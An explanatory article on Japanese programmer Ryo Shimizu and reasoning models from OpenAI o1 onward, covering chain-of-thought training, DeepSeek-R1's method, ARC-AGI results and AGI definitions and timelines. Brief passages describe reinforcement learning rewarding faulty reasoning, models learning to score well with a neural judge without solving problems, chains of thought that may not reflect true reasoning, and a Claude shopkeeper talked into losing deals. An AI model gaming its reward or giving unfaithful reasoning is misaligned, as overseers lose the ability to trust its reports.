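# Ryo Shimizu on reasoning models, from OpenAI o1 onward

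## Who Ryo Shimizu is and what reasoning models are

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮, known online as shi3z) is a Japanese programmer, founder of AI companies and author who explains artificial intelligence to general readers. Since September 2024, the field has focused largely on reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The American company OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, that month. Many people saw it as a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Shimizu approaches that claim as a programmer who has sold AI systems to businesses.

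### Shimizu's career and readers

Shimizu was born in 1976 in Nagaoka, Niigata Prefecture. As a student at the University of Electro-Communications, he worked on the operating system for a Microsoft games console. He joined Dwango, later known for the video site Niconico, in 1998 and served as vice president of its North American arm until he founded his own software company, UEI, in 2003. In 2005, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, recognised him as a "genius programmer".

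UEI, which Shimizu founded, grew to about 130 people. He told Ryōtarō Washio (鷲尾諒太郎), in *あらゆる産業がAI化する時代を、僕らが作る* ("We will build the age when AI enters every industry"), that he had run the firm on instinct and found he could not handle an organisation of more than 20. Around then he decided to build a handwriting tablet called enchantMOON, purely because he wanted to. It drew offers of collaboration from several companies, including Sony Computer Science Laboratories, a research arm of Sony. He chose Sony partly because its people kept a promise by giving him a hundred times the budget when he asked for it after a meagre first year.

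UEI and the Sony laboratory set up Ghelia in June 2017, with Shimizu as president and chief executive. Ghelia built custom AI systems for other companies. For the tutoring company Try Group, it made a test that finds a pupil's weak topics in ten minutes, where the usual diagnostic tests took hours. It also made a system that picks practice problems for the pupil's target entrance exam. Tens of thousands of pupils took Try's tests to supply the data. Washio's interview appeared on the website of an investor in Ghelia, so it presents the business favorably. But it shows what Shimizu was selling and gives his rule that an AI project is worth doing only if the customer profits from it. By October 2026, the Japanese press was introducing him as Ghelia's founder.

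Shimizu (清水, 2016) published *よくわかる人工知能* ("Understanding Artificial Intelligence") a year before Ghelia was founded. The book introduces general readers to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. Its publisher, Kadokawa, promoted it by citing a computer's victory over a professional Go player, and promised conversations with leading researchers and an early look at the world of 2025. Shimizu has also written an introduction to programming as part of a general education, and has held a visiting research post at the University of Tokyo.

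Besides books, Shimizu writes a blog on note, a Japanese publishing platform, and a column for the technology site WirelessWire News, both for anyone curious about computers. He also appears in the trade press for working programmers. DeveloperZine's *教養とは、トークンを減らす技術である。清水亮氏が語るAI時代のエンジニアの資質*, published in October 2026, draws on an interview he gave to the AI magazine AIdiver. Its headline begins "Culture is the art of using fewer tokens". A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes, and companies charge for the model's use by the token. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Shimizu reported an error in running InternLM 2.5, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), on a machine with four data-centre graphics processors.

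### From predicting text to working a problem

An ordinary language model produces text one token at a time. It takes everything written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | question) = p(y₁ | question) × p(y₂ | question, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | question, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

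where y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. Training on a vast body of text adjusts the model's parameters until the continuations that people really wrote come out as probable. The procedure has a weakness on hard questions. The model spends about the same amount of computation on each token, whether that token is a comma or the result of a long calculation, and it cannot take back a token it has already written.

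Take a small problem. A shop raises the price of an 8,000-yen lamp by 25 per cent, then cuts the new price by 20 per cent. What does the lamp cost now? A model that must give the figure at once has to produce it in a single step, and a tempting continuation is 8,400 yen, because 25 minus 20 is 5 and 5 per cent of 8,000 is 400. A model that writes out its working goes another way. A quarter of 8,000 is 2,000, so the price rises to 10,000. A fifth of 10,000 is 2,000, so it falls to 8,000. As a check, 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and the lamp costs what it did at the start. Each line is an easy prediction given the line before it, and the written lines serve as a memory. (Current models manage a sum this small either way. The difference shows on problems with dozens of such steps.)

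Those intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. A 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google made the idea well known by showing that large models did better on arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt contained worked examples. Wei later moved to OpenAI and worked on o1. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* includes an early example of what had changed. Someone asked o1-preview how many words its reply would contain, a question that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had failed. An ordinary model has to choose a number before it finishes the sentence. After working for ten seconds, o1-preview correctly replied, "There are seven words in this sentence."

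Prompting only draws on the reasoning a model picked up from its training text. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, builds on that reasoning. The model attempts a problem with a known answer many times, a program checks each final answer, and the training makes the successful chains of reasoning more probable and the failed ones less so. Nobody has to write out the ideal solution. Over many thousands of problems, the model comes to rely more on habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as splitting a task into parts or trying a second method.

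Checking only the final answer can reward faulty reasoning. A chain that reads "the price went up and then down, so it is back where it began" also ends at 8,000 yen, and it gets the full reward even though its argument is wrong. The written chain also may not be a true record of how the model reached its answer. The method works best where a program can check the answer, so it suits mathematics and code better than legal advice or fiction.

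### DeepSeek-R1, a published method

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version of this training in a January 2025 paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, an ordinary language model with 671 billion parameters, and first applied reinforcement learning to it without any worked examples. They called the result R1-Zero. During training, the model received one reward for a correct answer, checked by a fixed rule or software tests, and another for separating its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network as the judge at this stage, because a model in training can learn to score well with such a judge without solving the problem.

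The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, scores each attempt against its siblings. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If the model tries the lamp problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempt and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, within limits that stop the model changing too much in one step. A rare success therefore has a strong effect on training. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing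 from the group, so the difficulty of the problems matters a great deal.

During training, R1-Zero's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began revisiting its own steps without being shown how. The chains were also hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then had the improved model generate many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and factual questions, and retrained the base model on all of these. A final round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning.

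The paper also reports that the team tried rewarding individual steps of the working and using the kind of tree search found in Go programs, but gave up on both at scale. DeepSeek released R1's parameters under a licence that permits commercial use, along with smaller models trained on R1's output, some small enough to run on a home computer. It did not release the training data, so others could run R1 and imitate the method but not repeat the training exactly.

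### Paying for longer thought

Once a model can make use of a long chain, increasing test-time compute becomes a new way to get better answers. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers, as opposed to the power used to train it. The simplest way to increase it is to let the chain run longer. Another is to run several chains and take the most common answer. If a single chain is right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 68 per cent of the time, but the model generates about five times as many tokens. Voting helps here only if a single chain is right more often than wrong. At 40 per cent, the majority is right only about 32 per cent of the time.

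When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose steadily with test-time compute. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. Willison (2024), a programmer with a widely read blog on language models, warned on the day of release that o1 was not a simple step up from GPT-4o, because its better reasoning came with major trade-offs in cost and performance. Wei conceded, in a remark Willison relayed, that strong test results do not necessarily lead to improvements users notice.

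OpenAI explained much less than DeepSeek would four months later. In its announcement, which the developer n0bisuke copied into public notes titled *OpenAI o1*, the company said it had trained the models to spend more time thinking before they respond. It confirmed that it had used reinforcement learning but withheld the model's size, the training problems and the details of the rewards. It also hid the chain of thought. In *OpenAI o1-preview*, a blog post from the time, Kuga regretted that users could see only a summary and had to guess at the training. OpenAI admitted that its reasons for hiding the chain of thought were partly commercial. It also wanted to be able to monitor a chain that it had not trained to look presentable.

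Customers still paid for the hidden reasoning tokens, at the output rate. The developer's note *OpenAI o1の動作原理* ("How OpenAI o1 works"), drawing on OpenAI's guide, explained that the model discarded these tokens after each answer and kept only the visible exchange. Anyone testing o1 from outside OpenAI, including Shimizu, could therefore judge its answers, response time and cost, but not its reasoning.

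The main releases followed one another within eight months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 and publishes test results, without opening the model to the public |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its parameters and a paper on the method |
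| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3, which can search the web and run code while it works on an answer |

For almost four months, nearly everyone with an opinion on o3 was relying on its published scores. A comment from that winter is therefore a different kind of evidence from one made after April by someone who had used the model.

### Why "AGI" has no agreed definition

Reasoning models made an old dispute over what to call intelligence more pressing. They improved fastest on problems with checkable answers, and people disagree about how far success on such problems indicates intelligence in general.

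OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a gold medal in mathematics counts for little unless the same system can also do a wide range of jobs. The definition also leaves open whether physical work counts, which greatly affects whether a system qualifies. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, excludes physical work and replaces the single threshold with a scale. A "competent" AGI on this scale does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks. The paper places the chatbots of 2023 one level lower, as "emerging" AGI.

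François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled at nearly any task with enough training data. In his view, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns something it was not prepared for. A reasoning model trained on many contest problems could pass Morris's test in mathematics and still do poorly on Chollet's.

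In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had agreed on a financial definition of AGI for contractual purposes. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of earning at least $100 billion in profit. Because this definition depends on profit rather than intellectual ability, a system that solved every open problem in mathematics might not qualify.

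## What Shimizu reported from using the models

Searches turned up no post by Shimizu on o1 or DeepSeek-R1, and they did not cover o3 or later models by name. He has both a blog and a column, so he may well have written about any of these. The remaining sources are the InternLM error report and the October 2026 interview, which is about what AI can now program.

### A million tokens on four graphics processors

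The model in the error report was internlm2_5-7b-chat-1m, from the Chinese InternLM project. It has about 7 billion parameters and came out in the summer of 2024, shortly before o1. It is an ordinary chat model, so Shimizu's attempt shows how he works but provides no evidence about reasoning models. The "1m" in the name refers to its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, which is a million tokens, or several long novels. Shimizu got the error he reported on Hugging Face while running the model at that full length on four A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. His report is discussion number one on the model's page, which suggests that he tried the long context, the model's main selling point, early.

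He needed a machine of that size. While a language model reads, it stores two lists of numbers for every token in every layer, so that it does not have to compute them again. This model has 32 layers, with 8 sets of 128 numbers in each list and 2 bytes per number:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

A million tokens therefore take about 131 gigabytes of memory, and the parameters add about 15 more, which is too much for one A100. Four A100s have 320 gigabytes in total, which is enough for both, but the software also needs working memory and can use a lot of it on a text this long. An error in such a run points to a problem with the software or the machine and is not evidence of how well the model understands a million tokens.

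The full DeepSeek-R1 model is too large for the memory of Shimizu's four processors. Its parameters fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than twice what the processors hold, and would not quite fit even at half a byte each. People who write about running "R1" on a desktop computer have usually run one of the smaller models derived from it, so the mistakes they report are usually the smaller model's rather than R1's.

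### A spreadsheet in half an hour

The October 2026 interview is about vibe coding, which means making software by telling an AI what you want and reading little or none of the code. The term dates from February 2025. DeveloperZine writes in its introduction that in the year and a half since then, AI has gone beyond prototypes and now writes a clone of a spreadsheet program in 30 minutes. This is the magazine's own claim, and it doesn't specify a model, so it is weaker evidence than a record of a session by Shimizu would be.

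How impressive this is depends on what counts as a clone. A spreadsheet is basically a grid of cells, some of which hold formulas that refer to other cells. Suppose A1 holds a monthly price, B1 adds 10 per cent tax to it, and C1 multiplies B1 by 12. When the price changes, the program has to recompute B1 before C1. It also has to reject any formula that makes A1 depend on C1, because the calculation would never end. Programmers solved these problems decades ago, and textbooks explain how. A person would still need days to write a decent version by hand, so half an hour is very fast.

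A replacement for Excel is a much bigger job. Excel has hundreds of built-in functions, and its files contain outdated quirks. For example, it treats 1900 as a leap year, an error Microsoft deliberately copied from an older program, Lotus 1-2-3, so that the two would agree on dates. A clone that looks complete can still open a company's old accounts incorrectly.

Building a spreadsheet is also a task well suited to an AI. Existing spreadsheets serve as the specification, and anyone can check a formula by typing it into Excel. Reasoning models train on checkable work like this. An application that nobody has built before has neither advantage, and its maker has to decide what it should do as well as get it to run.

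Willison (2026) describes a similar change in his work in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*. A few weeks after the term "vibe coding" appeared, he had written an article arguing that not all programming with AI is vibe coding. By May 2026, vibe coding and his other programming with AI had begun to merge, a realization he called disturbing. He and Shimizu are both experienced programmers, however, and may get more out of a coding tool in half an hour than a beginner would.

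### Education as a way to save tokens

The "culture" in the interview's headline is *kyōyō* (教養), which also covers the liberal arts and schooling. The claim that it saves tokens is most naturally read as practical advice: people who know the right concept can get what they want with one short request, while others need a long exchange.

The following example is not Shimizu's. A confectioner wants a program that reminds her each year to start making dumplings for the autumn moon-viewing festival. She knows only that the date changes each year, so she gives the AI the last few: 29 September 2023, 17 September 2024, 6 October 2025. The AI might fit a pattern to these dates, get the next year wrong, and need several corrections. If she knew some history, she could ask for the fifteenth day of the eighth month in the old lunisolar calendar. That description, which has nothing to do with programming,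 determines the date in every future year.

The cost of the longer exchange grows faster than the number of messages, because the model reads the earlier conversation again at every turn. If each request has q tokens and each visible answer has a tokens, then n exchanges use

input tokens = n × q + (q + a) × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

If each request has 200 tokens and each answer has 1,000, plus 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning billed once as output, one exchange uses 200 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. Five exchanges in one conversation use 13,000 input tokens, because earlier requests and answers are sent again each time, and 15,000 output tokens. In 2025, as Willison noted, OpenAI charged $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens for o1-pro, its most expensive model at the time. At those prices, the single exchange costs $1.83 and the five cost $10.95. With o1, at a tenth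 of the price, the difference is under a dollar. The difference matters much more to a company whose AI agents work all day than to someone with one question.

A longer request can reduce the total number of tokens used. The blog Clay Tech (2026), in *自作アプリデバッグ物語* ("A tale of debugging my own app"), describes a tool that a programmer built to track manga release dates. For one series, the tool skipped volume 16, which was available for pre-order, and searched for a volume 17 that had not been announced. Claude, the AI helping with the code, suggested that the tool had confused the paper and digital editions, but the blogger ruled that out by checking a bookshop's list. The model inside the tool, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not have the current date, so it could not determine which volumes were already published. The blogger added the date to the prompt, along with an instruction to exclude books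 on pre-order, and the count was then correct.

Seeing that "published" depends on today's date took no code, which fits Shimizu's idea well. But the idea may apply less as models improve. A strong model could probably recognise the moon-viewing festival from three dates, or ask what the confectioner meant. Her knowledge would then save few tokens, though she would still need it to notice a wrong answer. Nobody appears to have measured the saving. Researchers could do so with a simple test, giving the same task to people with and without the relevant background and counting the tokens each group uses before the result is right.

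### How far one user's trial can be trusted

The blogger at Clay Tech first tried to fix the error by telling the model to count only paper volumes. The correct answer was 15, but three runs returned 15, 16 and 16, so the first run alone would have made the problem look solved. The blogger then found the real cause and added the date to the prompt, and three more runs all returned 15.

Even three successes in a row are weak evidence that a model is reliable. If a model succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, it succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ. A model that is right only half the time will therefore still manage three in a row one time in eight. Statisticians often rule out the values of p that would make the observed run less than 5 per cent likely. By that standard, one success rules out only rates below 5 per cent, three rule out rates below about 37 per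 cent, and it takes around 30 to rule out everything below 90 per cent. A single spreadsheet written in 30 minutes shows that a model can do the task, which is worth knowing if that was impossible a year earlier, but it leaves the success rate almost entirely unknown.

Readers also see a skewed sample of trials, because people like to publish the striking ones. If a model succeeds at a task one time in five and ten people each try it once, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one gets a success, and whoever does is most likely to write about it.

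*Testing o1-preview on difficult coding problems*, from Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for testing AI, describes a repeated test run on the day OpenAI released the model. The test used five practice problems from Meta's 2023 Hacker Cup, a programming contest. GPT-4o had solved 20 per cent. Over five trials, o1-preview averaged 36 per cent, or 52 per cent when it could retry once. The 36 per cent is the fair comparison with GPT-4o unless GPT-4o also gets a retry. A user who tried one problem once would have thought o1-preview brilliant or useless, depending on luck. Even with 25 attempts, chance alone could easily shift the result by ten points.

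In *ChatGPT (o1-preview) にテストを渡してコードを実装させるとどうなるか試した*, on the Japanese programmers' site Zenn, the developer sterashima78 gave o1-preview a set of software tests for a small web application and asked for the least code that would pass them. In earlier experiments with other models, the developer had worked back and forth with the AI. This time the developer sent all the tests in one message, because o1-preview reportedly did better when given everything at once. That change alone could have improved the result, so the developer gave GPT-4o the same message. Many people who compare models informally skip this step and credit the new model with the effect of a better prompt.

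Regular users can describe how a tool feels to work with, including whether the wait is bearable, whether the answers need constant checking, and whether the price seems fair. Benchmarks capture this less well. After his years at Ghelia, Shimizu is well placed to judge it. But impressions depend on more than the model's ability. In May 2025 Willison admitted that he thought less of o3 because OpenAI had released o4-mini alongside it, and that he still could not say how o3 compared with o1-pro, which cost 15 times as much.

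An individual can run a better test without a laboratory. Before building the manga tool, the blogger at Clay Tech tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more expensive Sonnet 5.5 against a list of correct release dates, and Haiku scored higher. A third model, Opus, drafted the list and had to cite both a publisher and a bookshop for each date, and a person checked the doubtful entries.

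## What Shimizu said about AGI, and the published evidence

Searches found no statement by Shimizu on AGI, so there is no known definition or forecast of his to test. Later results are relevant to two claims he made about machine intelligence before 2024. He said that a machine able to win at Go could also take over decisions that only people used to make. He also wrote that machines gain such abilities by learning from examples, without anyone first working out how intelligence works.

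### From Go to running a company

Winning at Go is described as the real value of AI in a heading in Washio's interview, from about 2020, by which Shimizu meant the judgement behind the win. He said that people at the AI conferences he had attended around the world were most amazed by a program that wins at Go, not one that tells cats from dogs. To win, the program has to analyse the position, judge it and form a strategy. Until then, only people had made the final decision, in business as elsewhere. Shimizu thought an AI could now read a company's profit-and-loss account and balance sheet and make management decisions, and that with enough data it would make them more accurately than people.

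He compared the moment to the early internet, which he had watched as a student from 1994. New companies kept appearing then, and many people doubted that society would change so fast. The comparison is a kind of forecast, though one without a date.

Research from long before reasoning models supports part of his claim. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of the studies. Simple formulas therefore often predict better than trained experts when the question is fixed and the data are good.

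Running a company is usually a different kind of problem. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from about 30 million positions in human games and then from playing itself, and every game had a clear winner. A company that closes its books each quarter produces only 400 sets of accounts in a century, and its managers never find out what would have happened if they had decided differently.

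Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried something close to Shimizu's idea in 2025, when it let Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to people who asked. In a second phase, which Anthropic reported that December, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, though staff could still talk them into bad deals. Measuring profit was easier than dealing with customers, who, unlike a Go opponent, could ask for discounts.

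### Learning without a theory of intelligence

Shimizu's second claim comes from *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup*, a nippon.com essay first published in Japanese in March 2017. The essay is almost certainly his, since the site's profile, *Shimizu Ryō*, lists a single article by him, from April 2017. He sorted AI into three generations. The first was Alan Turing's early ideas, including neural networks. The second was signal and information processing, where he said more than 90 per cent of researchers worked. The third was deep learning.

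The second generation, as he described it, believed that people could understand intelligence logically and then rebuild it. For machine translation, that meant studying the patterns of language. In November 2016, Google released a system that instead learned from countless examples, and it translated much better. Shimizu wrote that Japanese researchers had to accept that this might be the way forward or risk continuing toward a dead end. He had seen resistance to deep learning when Japan's economy ministry asked him to help plan two sessions on it for a 2016 symposium, and one academic joked that nobody would come to a session with those words in its title.

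DeepSeek-R1-Zero was a stronger test of this idea than translation, because step-by-step reasoning is what the second generation most expected to have to design by hand. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek gave the model only rewards, with no worked solutions. DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students with 30 problems across two papers. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. According to the January 2025 paper, the model's average score rose during training from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, or from about 5 problems to about 21. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7 per cent, or 26 problems. The September 2024 version of o1 scored 74.4 and 83.3 per cent on the same two measures.

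*Nature* later published the work. Its Japanese press release, Nature Asia's *人工知能:DeepSeek-R1 AIモデルの背後にある科学* ("The science behind the DeepSeek-R1 AI model"), presents the main finding as improved reasoning through reinforcement learning alone, with less human involvement. That is true of the reinforcement learning, but the base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal of mathematics.

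How much did the rewards add, then? In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared several models before and after this kind of training, and let each make many attempts at the same problem. With one attempt, the trained models won easily. With hundreds, the untrained ones caught up and often solved more of the problems. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

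1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue's team concluded that the training mostly made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach.

That is still most of what matters to someone who needs one good answer. Whatever the training adds, it has not confined models to problems that people had already solved. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. By then, school contests were no longer a useful measure. In July, AFP had reported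 perfect scores for two Chinese companies' systems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which is much harder than the AIME.

Shimizu's 2017 bet on learning has held up very well. It doesn't show how far learning in mathematics carries over to other areas, which is what arguments about AGI are mostly about.

### What the ARC puzzles measured

In 2019, François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficient learning of unfamiliar things, built a test for it called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. For example, the first grid might always contain several shapes, one of them with a hole, and the second might show only that shape, coloured red. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering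 earlier rules helps very little.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, tried o1-preview within a day of its release. The model solved about 21 per cent of the 400 public puzzles, no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, and took about ten minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize put "AGI remains unsolved" at the top of its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

Three months later, o3 solved 82.8 per cent of the same public set for $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. A second run with about 172 times the compute solved 91.5 per cent, which reduced the number of unsolved puzzles from about 69 to 34. ARC Prize did not publish the cost of that run, but at the same price per unit of compute it would have cost more than $1.1 million. On average, each doubling of the compute added only a little over one percentage point.

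Anyone can download the public puzzles, so a model may have seen them in training. ARC Prize therefore also tested o3 on 100 puzzles it had kept off the internet, and o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with the extra compute. Researchers at New York University had found that ordinary people averaged 64 per cent on the public set. Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough but said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

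### Marcus's objection and the later results

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims companies make for language models, thought the excitement over o3 was misplaced. He considered it unfair to compare o3 with earlier models, because OpenAI had trained o3 on most of ARC's public training puzzles and the earlier models had no such preparation. The demonstration covered mathematics, code and grid puzzles, but not everyday situations, where Marcus had been collecting silly mistakes by language models for years. Outside scientists could not yet try the model. He thought a high score in a few well-defined areas did not show general intelligence.

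Test results for the version of o3 released to customers in April 2025 partly supported what he said. It differed from the version tested in December, and it scored 41 or 53 per cent on the unpublished puzzles, depending on how long it reasoned. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released that March that people could still solve, it scored under 3 per cent.

The best reply to Marcus is a September 2026 result on ARC-AGI-3, a test that replaces the grids with small interactive worlds. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and how the world behaves, and plan its moves. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two ways. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning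 from one request to the next.

That 37-point gap is easy to misread because a game takes many requests. If the software drops the model's private reasoning after each one, the model has to rebuild its theory of the game from whatever remains in the record. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly. The standard score is right for comparing companies, but the score with the adapter is a better guide to what Astra can do, and it leaves the test almost no room to measure further improvement.

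This greatly weakens Marcus's complaint about preparation, since nobody can memorise the rules of a world they have to discover. It does less to weaken his complaint about narrowness, because the worlds in ARC-AGI-3 are small, respond at once, and can be scored by a program. An office has none of those advantages, as Claude's attempt to run the shop showed.

### "AGI has arrived"

Some people in the industry consider the question settled. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both men also have a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells the technology they were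 describing and Nvidia sells the chips it runs on.

In the same month, 産総研マガジン's *AGIとは？* (2026) ("What is AGI?") warned Japanese readers about this. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, one of Japan's largest public research bodies, produced this public explainer with help from Yasuhiro Katagiri, who heads the institute's AI research centre. Researchers have no agreed account of human intelligence, so everyone who imitates it defines AGI differently. Claims about AGI therefore tend to become *ittamon-gachi*, roughly "whoever says it first wins", and companies can use them as advertising. The article advises readers to ask exactly what the speaker means.

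The 産総研マガジン article says that language models, which were weak at logical thinking a few years ago, can now solve problems that trouble leading mathematicians. It predicts further steady gains in mathematics and programming, and cites Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that AGI could come in as little as five to ten years. Readers could find this forecast and the claim that AGI was already here in the same month, and OpenAI's leaders were a source for both.

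Astra's scores are strong evidence of AGI under Chollet's definition. They are much weaker evidence under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, because no set of puzzles can establish that.

### 2027 or 2050

Even forecasters who define their terms disagree by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest date gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

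The Forecasting Research Institute had polled a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, that April and May. It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

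Those dates assume that the milestone comes this century, so they are earlier than they would be without that assumption. For example, if a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it comes this century, and a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2050 if so, her overall chance for 2050 is 40 per cent.

The wording explains some of the gap. Under "every occupation," a single profession that AI can't yet do is enough to delay the date, while "virtually all tasks" allows a few exceptions. But the AI Futures Project has the earlier date even though it requires AI to beat top experts, a higher bar than the 90th percentile. The underlying disagreement is probably about whether AI will speed up its own development. The project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one laboratory. If that continues, ten years of progress at today's pace could take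 two or three.

But the slowest part of research limits how much the whole can speed up. If a fifth of the work is waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research goes only five times faster. One laboratory's experience is also weak evidence for a claim about virtually all tasks. The panel's members gave their dates before Astra and before most of the year's mathematical results, so it would be unwise to plan a career around 2050.

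### What remains for engineers

Shimizu discussed careers in the second part of his October 2026 interview. Writing programs used to be most of an engineer's job, but people now spend more of their time waiting while AI writes the code. DeveloperZine's summary opens with the question of what that leaves for the engineer. Shimizu answers that being human remains, and that skill at implementation is no longer what matters most. He sees value moving to psychology, to the broad education he had already recommended for saving tokens, and to ordinary kindness, such as picking up an empty can when nobody is looking. The headline describes the engineer the age needs as someone who can think of something for somebody else.

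This view differs considerably from the one in the Ghelia interview, where Shimizu expected AI to take over judgement and said little about what people would keep. The two views are compatible, because a program can play Go without deciding whether the game is worth playing, and a manager can't learn from a balance sheet whom the company ought to help. Even at Ghelia, Shimizu insisted on working out with the customer where AI would be most useful, and by 2026 he treated that first step as nearly the whole job.

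It would probably not stay a human job under AGI. Psychology and general education are forms of knowledge, and language models have a great deal of both. Models can also express kindness in words. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 medical questions from a public internet forum, without telling them which were which. The professionals rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, against under 5 per cent of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers typing short answers in their spare time, so the comparison favours ChatGPT, but the study used a model from before o1.

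The empty can is a good example because nobody asked for it to be picked up. The chatbot in Ayers's study answered a question someone had already asked, but Shimizu's engineer notices a need before anyone has written it down and cares enough to act on it. None of the tests described above measures this. It is also hard to make a living from such kindness, because employers can't pay for it if nobody sees it.
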